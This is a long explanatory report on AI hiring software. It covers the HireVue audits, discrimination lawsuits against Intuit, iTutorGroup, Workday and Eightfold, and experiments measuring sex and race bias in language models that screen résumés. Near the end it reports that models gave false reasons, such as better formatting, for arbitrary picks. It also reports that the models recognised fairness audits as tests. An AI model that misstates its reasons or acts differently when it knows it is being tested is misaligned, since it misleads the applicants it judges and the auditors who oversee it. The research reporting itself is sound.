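HireVue set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring, often because the answers were very short. Minority candidates gave such answers more often, so their videos went to a human more often. HireVue closed this gap by letting the software score short answers too. But the software may give a low score to a person who says only "I don't know", so equal rates of human review don't guarantee equal results.

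The auditors relied on HireVue's own account of which fixes it had made. They also left open two questions that later became important. HireVue was still studying how accents affected scores, and it often lacked the data to test for bias based on disability.

### A deaf employee at Intuit

In March 2025 the ACLU filed a complaint against HireVue and Intuit, which makes the TurboTax software, on behalf of a woman it identified as D.K. She is deaf, speaks with a deaf accent and belongs to the Pawnee, a Native American people. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), she had worked for Intuit every tax season since late 2019 and earned a bonus each year. By 2021 she was a lead, supporting a team of about 400 tax associates.

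Speech software that checked whether Intuit staff followed their scripts had already given D.K. low marks in her first year because it misheard her. Her supervisors said they could not fix the measure and moved her from phone calls to text chat. In 2023 she warned the chair of Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue interviews might exclude disabled applicants.

The next year her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion, and Intuit asked her to take a HireVue interview. She requested captions typed by a human. Intuit told her to turn on HireVue's subtitles, but she found no such option and relied on less accurate captions from her web browser. Intuit rejected her in August 2024. She later received an email with advice to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening."

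The ACLU argues in the complaint that HireVue's software probably mistranscribed D.K.'s speech as well. If one program transcribes speech and another scores the transcript, a transcription error can lower the score of a good answer. The ACLU cites research by Robin Zhao and colleagues (2024), who tested several speech recognition systems and found that they got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. This finding makes the argument plausible, but the study did not test HireVue's product.

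HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, disputed the main premise, telling HR Dive that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment." Intuit called the allegations "entirely without merit" and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

Friedman could be right, since many employers have bought HireVue's video software without the scoring. The complaint's evidence that AI scored this interview is indirect. D.K. inferred it from the generic wording of the feedback email and the address it came from. If a person did the scoring, the argument about faulty transcripts fails, but the claim that Intuit denied her proper captions doesn't depend on AI.

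Intuit and HireVue know how Intuit scored D.K.'s interview, but she had to guess. She asked for her personnel file in October 2024, and by the time of the complaint Intuit had given her only a few documents. Other applicants would have the same difficulty. V2 Radio's *Unemployed Britons turning up to job interviews* reports that HireVue would not disclose which clients use which AI tools.

The ACLU filed the case with Colorado's civil rights agency and the EEOC, and no ruling appears to be public. D.K.'s federal race claim relies on disparate impact, which the Justice Department's lawyers want to restrict, but her disability claims rest on a separate statute. In October 2026, the ACLU (2026) complained to California's civil rights agency about another vendor, Criteria Corporation. In one of Criteria's tests, applicants match facial expressions to emotions, and the ACLU argues that the test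 may screen out autistic people.

### Whether the scores predict job performance

The best argument for HireVue's custom scores is that the company trained them on employees' actual results. Zuloaga told SHRM that facial movements had correlated with performance in some customer-facing jobs. But a model can fit the data it was trained on and still predict poorly for new applicants. If a developer measures 10,000 irrelevant features in 200 employees, about 500 of those features will seem related to performance by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Developers can guard against this by testing the model on people whose data was not used to train it.

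A stronger test would score applicants, hide the scores from the employer, hire some people from every tier and compare their work a year later. Neither Harwell's article nor ORCAA's audit reports such a test. The benefits that employers described to Harwell were mostly speed and cost. Hilton cut its average hiring time from six weeks to five days. That is valuable to Hilton, but it isn't evidence that the scores predict job performance, because software that picked people at random would have saved as much time.

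ORCAA checked the ready-made models and found that they accurately predicted the score a trained human reviewer would have given, or the result of a psychometric test. Predicting reviewers' scores is useful only if the reviewers are good judges of candidates. Suppose the software's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with reviewers' ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with later performance. If the software's scores contain no information about performance beyond what the ratings capture, their correlation with performance is 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24.

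DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2024) analyzed an adaptability assessment that sorts applicants into three tiers. Comparing how often each group reaches a tier can reveal a disparity, but not whether people in the top tier are better at the job.

The evidence against scoring faces is stronger. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a neuroscientist, led a review of more than 1,000 papers on facial expressions and emotion. The review found that software had become good at detecting movements such as a frown but remained poor at interpreting them. As Barrett told Harwell, people also scowl when concentrating.

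That objection does not apply to HireVue's current product, which relies mainly on what applicants say. Merve Hickok, a specialist in AI ethics, told SHRM that word choice and intonation had no credible causal link with success at work either. Parker replied that the software mainly assesses the content of answers, and that asking everyone the same questions makes comparisons consistent. Content is a more plausible guide to ability than a smile, at least for jobs that involve explaining things, but it may be less useful for judging make-up artists, who do much of their work with their hands.

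The three make-up artists' good records are only weak evidence against the scores, because even a useful test will misjudge some capable people. But a test with good average accuracy could still fail someone like D.K. If a test judges 70% of 990 hearing applicants correctly but misjudges all 10 deaf applicants, its overall accuracy is still 69.3%. A vendor that doesn't know which applicants are deaf would probably never notice the problem.

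## Rejected applicants in court: iTutorGroup, Workday and Eightfold

D.K. had to guess how Intuit had scored her interview. An applicant to iTutorGroup, which hired people in the United States to tutor students in China online, applied twice and found out in about a day why its software had rejected her.

### One applicant and two birth dates

According to the EEOC, iTutorGroup set its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant gave her real birth date and was rejected immediately. HR Dive reported that when she sent the same information with a more recent birth date, the company offered her an interview. Her one-person test was much like the name-swap test Collier ran at St George's.

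The EEOC tried to settle out of court, then sued iTutorGroup in May 2022 under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), the federal law that protects people aged 40 and over. It said the software had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. In August 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay those applicants $365,000, an average of less than $1,825 each. The company denied the allegations, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, and no court ruled on them.

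HCAMag's *iTutorGroup to pay $365,000 to settle EEOC discriminatory hiring suit* reported that the settlement also included measures to prevent discrimination and that the EEOC would monitor the company's compliance. The measures probably had little immediate effect, because iTutorGroup had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States. In the EEOC's announcement, one of its lawyers said that federal law protects fully remote workers as employees if the company closely controls how they work.

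A fixed rule like this is unusually easy to prove. It produces the same result every time, so an applicant who changes only her birth date and gets a different result has strong evidence of what the rule is. The rule also used age directly, so the EEOC did not need to compare rejection rates or argue about proxies for age.

A scoring model that only lowers older applicants' chances would be much harder to catch. Suppose it gives interviews to 10% of younger applicants and 5% of otherwise identical older ones. A woman who applied twice, once with each birth date, would get two rejections more than 85% of the time and learn nothing about whether her age mattered. Someone would need about 430 such pairs of applications to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap wasn't luck.

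iTutorGroup's program apparently just compared an applicant's birth date with a cut-off. People often call the case the first AI hiring case that the EEOC settled, but Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's yearly review, says the agency had never brought its own suit over an employer's use of AI. That is right if AI means software that learns.

### More than 100 rejections and one vendor

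Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023 for discrimination by race, age and disability, as Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software. He says every one of them turned him down, but he had no single rule to test.

Mobley sued the vendor, Workday, because the employers that rejected him all used its software. Each employer could have explained its decision by pointing to a better candidate, so a lawsuit over one rejection would have had little evidence behind it. But even 100 rejections are weak evidence on their own, because the applicant can't see how the other applicants did.

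The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 for roughly that reason. Proskauer (2024), a law firm, reported that the court found Mobley's own experience was not enough to show that a specific practice caused a broad disparity. It was also unclear whose use of the tools he was challenging. The court let him try again.

His new complaint described the software's role in more detail. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) cites an application that he sent at 12:55 a.m. and that was rejected within the hour. A recruiter probably didn't read it at that time of night. But the speed doesn't show that AI was involved, since a fixed screening question chosen by the employer would have rejected him just as quickly.

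### When a vendor is the employer's agent

Federal discrimination law covers employers and their agents. Workday argued that it was neither because it only supplied software. On July 12, 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Mobley could try to prove that Workday was an agent (Karasik, Maatman and Schaller, *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*). Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday part of their traditional job of deciding which applicants to reject and which to move forward.

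Lin was concerned that if vendors could never be agents, an employer could pass the screening to a discriminatory program and the program's maker would escape liability. But she also set a limit, and Law and the Workplace (2024) cites her example of a spreadsheet. If an employer uses spreadsheet software to sort applicants in a discriminatory way, the software's maker is not an agent, because it takes no part in choosing whom to hire.

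Under this theory, a vendor's liability depends on who supplies the criteria. If a vendor's product had merely applied an age limit like iTutorGroup's on the employer's instructions, only the employer would be liable. A vendor is much more exposed to liability if its model scores applicants' fit for the job on criteria the employer didn't set. Many products do both, so the same rejected applicant may have been screened by the employer's filter and scored by the vendor's model.

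At this stage, Lin had to assume that Mobley's description of the software was true. She did not decide whether Workday was an agent or whether its software treated anyone unfairly.

### An invitation to everyone over 40

Four other applicants over 40 then joined Mobley's suit. Each said they had sent hundreds of applications through Workday, nearly always without success. On May 16, 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed for now as a group suit that other applicants could opt into (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

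The suit covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020, and were "denied employment recommendations." To qualify, a person must have had an application that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened, with a result other than a recommendation to hire. Workday must also have passed that result to the employer, or the software must have rejected the person automatically.

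One of the tools at issue, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and an application and compares them. It labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or shows that a score is pending or unavailable. Lin thought an applicant rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation. She left the two sides to work out whether a "good" rating was a recommendation.

Workday objected that it doesn't recommend anyone and that the group therefore had no members. Lin pointed out that Workday's website advertised "job recommendations" driven by AI. The company also argued that employers use the tools differently and that applicants differ in their qualifications. Lin replied that the applicants all shared the question of whether the AI system has a disparate impact on people over 40.

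She also accepted that applicants who only want the practice to stop don't have to show that they would have got the job, because their injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Applicants who want money for a lost job may have to prove more, and the court could hear those claims individually later.

The standard at this stage was deliberately low, and meeting it only meant that the court would notify people who might want to join. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software during the period, and warned that a notice could reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that if there had been widespread discrimination, its scale was no reason to withhold notice.

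In February 2026 the applicants' lawyers, Wiggins Childs (2026), announced that people had until March 7 to join. More than 15,000 did, a small share of those who might qualify. If 10 million people were eligible, which is far below Workday's guess, about one in 670 signed up. Most people over 40 who failed to get a job through Workday don't know whether its AI rated them, and many would not have remembered which of their applications used its platform.

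### What the court decided in 2026

The applicants' request to sue as a class was due on January 16. A week earlier, they asked for six more months, according to the same court's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026). They blamed Workday for handing over documents late or incompletely and said they had put off "virtually all depositions", the interviews of witnesses under oath. Lin questioned whether their lawyers could handle the case. She wrote that the evidence suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a running list of developments in the case.

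Workday made the more basic argument that the ADEA doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact at all. The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have taken that view. Workday also pointed out that Congress had tried and failed to amend the law to cover applicants. If the argument had succeeded, the claim, which 15,000 people had joined, would have failed regardless of what the software did.

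Lin rejected it on March 6, the day before the deadline for joining. HR Dive (2026) reported that she gave little weight to the failed amendments because the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments. The EEOC's longstanding view that the law covers applicants persuaded her, although courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers. Workday can still appeal when the case ends, and the two contrary rulings give it a real chance of winning.

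That makes the June 22 ruling on California law more important. Workday had argued that California's employment discrimination law shouldn't apply to people who lived and sought work elsewhere. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Lin allowed the claims because the applicants alleged that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. The state's supreme court decided in 2023 that a company acting for employers can also be directly liable for its own part in hiring. The applicants could therefore still have a claim under state law if the federal age claim failed on appeal.

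The June ruling also let Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, pursue a disability claim based on proxies. She alleges that hiring software can pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave or a pattern of absence that fits treatment and recovery. In March the judge had dismissed an earlier version of the claim because it contained no facts about how the software would disadvantage people with physical disabilities.

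The court rejected other parts of the case on procedural grounds. FaithLinh Rowe could not add a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the applicants had never asked permission to include one. They also could not argue that Workday's use of the same tools to screen its own job candidates made it liable as an employer.

The remaining race claims concern Black applicants, who want to sue as a class, as BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported in September. The lawyers are also seeking classes for sex, age and disability. A class normally covers everyone who fits its description automatically, so it could include many more people than the opt-in suit on age, but the requirements for approval are stricter.

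Lin will hear arguments on both the classes and the future of the opt-in suit on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate.

### Workday's defense

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes two filings Workday made on November 10, 2026. Workday calls itself a software vendor that "made none of the decisions" the applicants challenge. It argues that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent. More than 11,500 organizations use its software, and each chooses which features to turn on.

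The applicants object to three Workday features. Besides Candidate Skills Match, they object to Spotlight, which measures how well an application matches a job, and Fetch, which suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday says two different companies built the features and trained them on different data, which would mean the case concerns more than one system. Spotlight and Fetch came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024.

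This is a reasonable objection to treating every applicant's experience as the same. If Spotlight marked older people down and Candidate Skills Match didn't, evidence about one wouldn't apply to the other. The court could split the group by feature, though that would leave out anyone whose employer had used none of the features.

Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who joined the case. Of the employers named in the applicants' sworn statements, fewer than one in five had turned on one of the challenged features (112 had, and nearly 500 had not). A rejection from a company that uses Workday is therefore weak evidence that Workday's AI rejected the applicant.

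The applicants can hardly be expected to know which employers had turned on Workday's AI features. At the 2025 hearing, Workday acknowledged that it can see which customers have done so, and that it can look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match rating if the customer agrees. Workday and its customers hold some of the missing evidence, but the applicants still bear the burden of proof.

Workday also argues that the applicants' own accounts suggest the AI made no difference, because they describe rejection or silence both from employers that used it and from employers that didn't. But nearly everyone who applies for jobs online is rejected most of the time. If employers without the AI rejected 95% of older applicants and employers with it rejected 97.5%, the AI would halve older applicants' chances. Yet a person who sent 20 applications to each group would expect 19 rejections from the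 first and 19 or 20 from the second. Nobody could notice that difference from personal experience, and measuring it reliably would take records on thousands of applicants.

Workday also told HR Dive that it does not train its AI recruiting tools to detect or use traits such as race, age or disability. That answers a charge of deliberate discrimination, but a model can still use a graduation year or a gap in employment as a proxy for such traits. Workday's better point is that the applicants' own expert did not analyze age and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. According to Workday, the expert had no age data. More than three and a half years after Mobley sued, his side had no statistical evidence for the age claim.

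### How much of the system the applicants can see

A US court normally makes a company hand over evidence only after the person suing has described a plausible claim. Rejected applicants therefore need some facts about a hidden system before they can ask to see it. Mobley failed this test in January 2024. He passed it in July by describing how the software worked and what employers used it for, based partly on Workday's marketing, and by setting out his record of rejections.

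Plaintiffs who reach discovery can't obtain everything. A request must be relevant and in proportion to what is at stake, and the company must possess or control the material. The company can also withhold confidential communications with its lawyers. Each of these limits has delayed Mobley's side, and two have kept it from getting important data.

In May 2025 the applicants asked Workday for the demographic groups of the people in the data it had used to check certain models for bias. Workday replied that "no such data exists", and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler accepted this in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). The answer is surprising from a company that says it tests for bias, because comparing groups requires knowing or estimating who is in them. Workday may have used other data for those tests or estimated people's groups.

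*California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes the most important ruling on evidence, which Beeler made on May 29, 2026. She held that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data from the applicants because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had publicly mentioned the testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", but she decided that this did not oblige the company to reveal the results.

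Accounts differ somewhat on what Workday did have to disclose. The news site PYMNTS reported that the company had to produce the historical data underlying its bias audits. If so, the applicants' expert could try to repeat the tests without seeing Workday's results. Maatman and colleagues, who discuss the ruling in more detail, say the judge refused the request for bias-testing data altogether.

Beeler also refused to make Workday produce data on the people who had applied to its customers. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) attributes the refusal almost entirely to the wording of Workday's contracts, under which each customer owns its data. The contracts let Workday disclose that data if a court orders it, and a year earlier Lin had cited this exception as a reason to think Workday could identify people to notify. Beeler decided that the exception did not give Workday control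 of the data, because Workday had no right to demand the data from customers whenever it liked.

The applicants can instead send a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, to each employer. Some employers have responded by telling them to ask Workday. Even if the employers cooperate, hundreds of companies may store their records differently, and collecting them all costs far more than getting one set from Workday.

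Workday had to hand over its own workforce filings with the federal government, because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff. These include the EEO-1 report, which counts a company's employees by job category, sex and race. The report contains no ages and no information on rejected applicants, so it can't show how the software scored anyone. It is mainly a clue to what Workday might have known about disparities in its own workforce.

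Applicant records would be far more useful. Suppose an employer supplies 10,000 applications with the software's ratings and each person's graduation year, which roughly indicates age. An expert might find that the software rated 30% of applicants under 40 "strong" but 21% of those over 40, an impact ratio of 0.7.

The applicants would still have to show that these ratings affected who advanced. Suppose the employer interviewed 20% of the people rated "strong" and 5% of everyone else, whatever their age. Then 9.5% of the younger applicants and about 8.2% of the older ones would get interviews. The impact ratio for interviews would be 0.86, above the usual warning threshold of 0.8, because the employer also interviewed some people with lower ratings. Workday could argue that the effect was small. The applicants could reply that when the software handles this many applications, even a small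 effect means many people miss out on an interview.

The ruling on bias tests also affects companies that haven't been sued. Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm that advises employers, recommend having lawyers direct the testing so that the results stay confidential. This may encourage some companies to test more, since they would be less afraid of having to give the results to an opponent. But a company could also find a serious disparity and keep the evidence from the people it harmed. CDF Labor Law says that a court or an agency may infer a disparity from missing data, which gives employers a reason to keep some records.

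### Treating a score like a credit report

Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, have tried to challenge hiring software in court without having to prove bias. On January 20, 2026, they sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks candidates for employers such as Microsoft and PayPal. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* relies mainly on that federal law, which regulates companies that compile reports on people for lenders, landlords and employers, and on similar California laws. They don't accuse Eightfold of treating one group worse than another.

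Fortune (2026) explained the comparison between Eightfold's rankings and credit scores. If a bank turns someone down because of a credit report, that person can find out what is in it and dispute mistakes. An employer that orders a background report must tell the applicant and get permission, and must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. If Eightfold's rankings count as such reports, applicants would gain these rights too.

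The applicants say Eightfold gathers information about people from online sources, including social media, and predicts their "likelihood of success" on a scale from 0 to 5. It also labels some of them "team player" or "introvert" before anyone at the employer has read the application, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) describes the central complaint as having no chance to correct errors. Kistler told The New York Times, "they're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issue," as quoted in LegalReader's *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for “Gatekeeping” Resumes* (2026).

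Eightfold disputes the claims and in April asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that the credit reporting law does not apply because it supplies software that employers build into their own systems, and this software analyzes information applicants have provided for the employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The case began in a California state court and later moved to the federal court that is also hearing Mobley's. No ruling on Eightfold's request appears to be public.

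If the software only compares a résumé with a job description, Eightfold looks like a supplier of tools, like the spreadsheet maker in Lin's example. If Eightfold adds facts collected elsewhere and sells employers the resulting profile, it looks more like a company that runs background checks. The two sides describe the product so differently that they may need to examine it in detail to settle the question, unless the judge first decides that the law doesn't apply.

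This kind of case has a large practical advantage for applicants. They don't need data on thousands of other people, because each claim concerns the applicant's own report. CDF Labor Law's *AI Lawsuit Pushes the Boundaries of AI Litigation* (2026) notes that most AI lawsuits focus on bias, while this one is about privacy. The applicants only have to prove that Eightfold produced a report and didn't follow the required steps.

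The remedy is also narrower. An engineer whose profile lists two years of experience instead of twelve could have it corrected and might then get an interview. But if the facts are right and the model gives less credit for attending a women's college, there is no error to correct. A woman who sees a score of 2 out of 5 still wouldn't know how the model scored equally qualified men. Access to scores could help if many applicants compared theirs, and an advocacy group could collect them and look for a pattern. For now, applicants can't compare scores because they can't see them.

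### The federal retreat

The federal government used to support Mobley's argument that the law covers Workday, and the EEOC filed a brief in favor of it. In 2023 the EEOC had also published guidance warning employers that they could be liable if AI tools screened out a protected group. The law firm Maynard Nexsen reports that the guidance is no longer on the agency's website.

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to stop or reduce their use of disparate impact in enforcing civil rights law. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* noted that Lin allowed the opt-in suit against Workday less than a month later. The EEOC has since given disparate impact cases low priority, and in June 2026 the Justice Department's lawyers called the agency's disparate impact guidelines unconstitutional.

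The order does not affect private lawsuits, as the law firm Fisher Phillips explains. It also does not affect cases like iTutorGroup's, because rejecting people for their birth dates is disparate treatment, which the federal government still opposes. The change matters most for machine-learning software, because the evidence against such software is almost always statistical.

The EEOC had never sued an employer over this kind of software, but it had a power that no private applicant has. When it investigates a charge, the agency can demand the employer's records before any lawsuit. It could have obtained applicants' ages and scores without first having to persuade a judge that the software was probably at fault. If it no longer uses that power in disparate impact cases, applicants have to find lawyers willing to pay for experts and years of argument over evidence, with no guarantee of recovering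 the cost.

The EEOC's suit against iTutorGroup took about 15 months from filing to settlement, while Mobley's suit will have lasted more than four years by the hearing in March 2027. That hearing will decide only whether people may sue together. If Lin breaks up the opt-in suit, each of the 15,000 people in it would have to continue alone, and few could afford to when the most they might win is compensation for a job they might not have got anyway.

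State agencies and laws can fill some of the gap, and California's law already gives Mobley's side a second legal basis for its claims. The federal retreat could also weaken the private cases. When Lin ruled that the federal age discrimination law protects applicants, she relied partly on the EEOC's longstanding view that it does. If the agency abandons that view before an appeal, Workday will have one more argument for overturning her decision.

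## What experiments find when today's AI models judge applicants

In experiments, many recent language models score women slightly higher than men with the same qualifications, the reverse of what Amazon's engineers found in their tool. Researchers run these tests by writing applications, changing the names and asking a model to judge them. Applicants who sue a vendor, by contrast, may wait years for data on how its software treats each group.

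### The name-swap test

The method comes from research on human recruiters. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published a field experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Some had names that Americans tend to read as white, such as Emily and Greg, and others had names they tend to read as Black, such as Lakisha and Jamal. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. The researchers had assigned the names themselves, so better qualifications could not explain the gap.

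Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, put that gap at about 3.2 percentage points, on a base of 6.5%. They also cite a larger experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), with about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies, in which white-sounding names had an advantage of 1.6 points.

Because a language model keeps no memory between separate requests, a researcher can give it the same résumé twice, once as Emily's and once as Greg's, and see whether the answer changes. An employer would probably notice the duplicate, so experiments on people have to compare averages across applications that differ slightly.

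### Thirteen models and 48,048 pairs

Gao and colleagues tested thirteen models for sex bias. For each of about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs, they invented pairs of applicants, a man and a woman with the same education, work history and age. The researchers showed each model one applicant at a time and told it to act as an HR manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. Each model judged 48,048 pairs.

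In most pairs, both applicants get the same answer, which gives no information about bias. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave different answers in 2,577 of 48,048 pairs. It said "yes" to only the man in 1,750 of them and to only the woman in 827. The difference of 923 pairs is a gap of 1.92 percentage points across all pairs, in favor of men.

No other model significantly favored men. Of the twelve newer ones, ten favored women and two showed no clear gap. The table gives some of the results.

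| Model | Gap in percentage points | Group favored |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.92 | Men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.80 | Women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.12 | Women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.18 | Women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.03 | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.11 | No clear gap |

The result for Gemma is the weakest, and it loses its significance under a stricter threshold that allows for the number of models tested.

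A gap is more serious when the model accepts fewer people. If Claude 3 Haiku accepted 60% of women, its gap of 5.8 points would mean that it accepted 54.2% of men, for an impact ratio of 0.90. If it accepted only 20% of women, the same gap would mean that it accepted 14.2% of men, and the ratio would be 0.71, below the usual warning threshold of 0.8. Every other model's gap was 2.12 points or less. A gap of that size is small for any one applicant, but a model with a two-point gap that screened 100,000 men would reject about 2,000 whom it would have accepted under women's names.

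Those men have the same complaint as the women whom Amazon's models marked down. Title VII protects both sexes, and when changing only the name changes the answer, the bias looks more like disparate treatment than disparate impact. Gao and colleagues also conclude that a screener that systematically favors either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment.

They read their results as a reversal between generations of models, but only one of their models dates from 2023. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) got a different result from models of that period. Their paper, *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, grew out of a 2024 thesis and tested GPT-3.5 and several other early models on 120 real résumés. Taken together, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. The choice of résumés and the wording of the question may therefore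 matter as much as the age of the model.

### Telling a model to ignore gender

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the preference for women also appears in Japan, where women hold only about 11% of management posts. The researchers converted 60 American résumés to the standard Japanese format and paired each in turn with 12 men's and 12 women's first names, always with the surname Sato. Five models, prompted in Japanese, scored the applicants from 1 to 10 for jobs as a finance manager, secretary, doctor or nurse.

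Women scored 0.16 points higher on average, as if about one woman in six got an extra point and the rest scored the same as the men. The gap was largest for GPT-4o and not statistically significant for Llama 3.3. Women scored higher for all four jobs, and even for fit with Japanese workplace culture. To the researchers, this last result suggests that the models' scores reflect a general preference for diversity rather than knowledge of Japanese companies.

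The résumés came from an earlier benchmark called JobFair. According to Hoffstedde and colleagues, GPT-3.5 had shown bias against men on that benchmark in healthcare, finance and construction. Gao and colleagues found the opposite with a version of the same model.

An employer that rents a model from a large developer usually can't retrain it, but it can change the instructions. Hoffstedde and colleagues told the models, in Japanese, to completely ignore the applicant's name and gender. The gap fell only from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change that could easily be chance. For Llama, the gap grew enough to become significant. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might work better.

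Gerszberg and colleagues also failed to reliably reduce bias in older models, whether they told the models to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion or asked them to explain their answers. Asking for explanations made the models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

Hoffstedde and colleagues also replaced the names with a placeholder, which removed nearly the whole gap. This was expected, since the man's and the woman's applications were identical without the names. The result confirms that the models were reacting to the names, but it doesn't show that hiding names would work on real résumés, where hobbies, colleges and writing style can still reveal a person's sex. GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder, apparently because of its safety filter, so an employer that hid names without checking for refusals could lose those applications.

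### Job descriptions, race and pay

The wording of the advertisement can change which sex scores higher. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) gave six small models 40 invented job advertisements. Half used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", which earlier research had linked to male-dominated jobs, and half used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". The candidates had identical profiles except for a label giving their sex. The models rated how strongly they would recommend the job to each candidate on a scale from 1 to 10.

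| Advertisement | Women's average score | Men's average score |
|---|---|---|
| "Competitive" wording | 6.72 | 6.85 |
| "Collaborative" wording | 7.53 | 7.11 |

The difference of 0.13 between women and men in the first row may well be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that women's scores fell by about 0.8 points when the wording was competitive, while the change in men's scores was not significant. The two sets of advertisements also named different jobs, but most of the drop remained when the researchers hid the job titles. A name-swap test that uses only one style of advertisement could miss this effect. The six models are small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and larger ones may behave differently.

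Bias can also affect people with a particular combination of traits. In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, researchers who tested leading models on about 361,000 invented résumés report that the models favored women but disadvantaged Black men. An employer that checks sex and race separately could miss this pattern. Suppose a model screens four groups of equal size and passes 32% of white women, 32% of Black women, 30% of white men and 24% of Black men. The impact ratio is 0.84 for men compared with women and 0.90 for Black applicants compared with white ones. Both are above 0.8, but the ratio for Black men compared with women is 0.75.

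An older University of Washington study found a strong bias against women. The three language models it tested favored women's names only 11% of the time when ranking résumés, and never favored Black men's names over white men's. These models measured how closely a résumé's text matched a job description, rather than answering "yes" or "no". They were more like the resemblance models that can learn from a mostly male workforce to penalize the word "women's". An employer could therefore use one kind of AI that favors men to find candidates and another that favors women to judge them.

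Models that prefer women in hiring may still recommend lower pay for them. When Gerszberg and colleagues asked what salary to offer, most of the models they tested recommended less for women. The gap was under three cents on the dollar across all industries, but reached 11 cents for one model in consulting.

### What ties and list order do to a test

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, asked nine models to compare pairs of résumés built from 186 real job advertisements. In some pairs one applicant had extra qualifications, and in others both had the same qualifications described in different words. The models were allowed to declare a tie, but most still picked a winner in more than 10% of the equal pairs. They sometimes justified the choice with a false reason, such as better formatting.

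When the researchers did not allow ties, the models tended to choose women over men and Black applicants over white ones, and they chose white men least often. GPT-5's choices were close to even. For a sales job that required German, the gaps shrank or reversed.

When one applicant was better qualified, the models' mistakes favored each group at similar rates. A name seems to matter mostly as a tiebreaker, so it is unlikely to hurt a man who is much better qualified. But many applicants for a popular job may be nearly equal, and a tiebreaker could then decide who gets an interview. Forcing a model to choose between two applicants can also make a small bias look large. If the model always rates the woman slightly higher, it will choose her every time, even though it might give both applicants a 7 on a ten-point scale.

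Tests that permit ties can have the opposite problem. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, four copies of one application under different names. The models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties are weak evidence that the models ignore race in particular. The test was also easy to recognize. When asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a check for fairness or bias 89% of the time.

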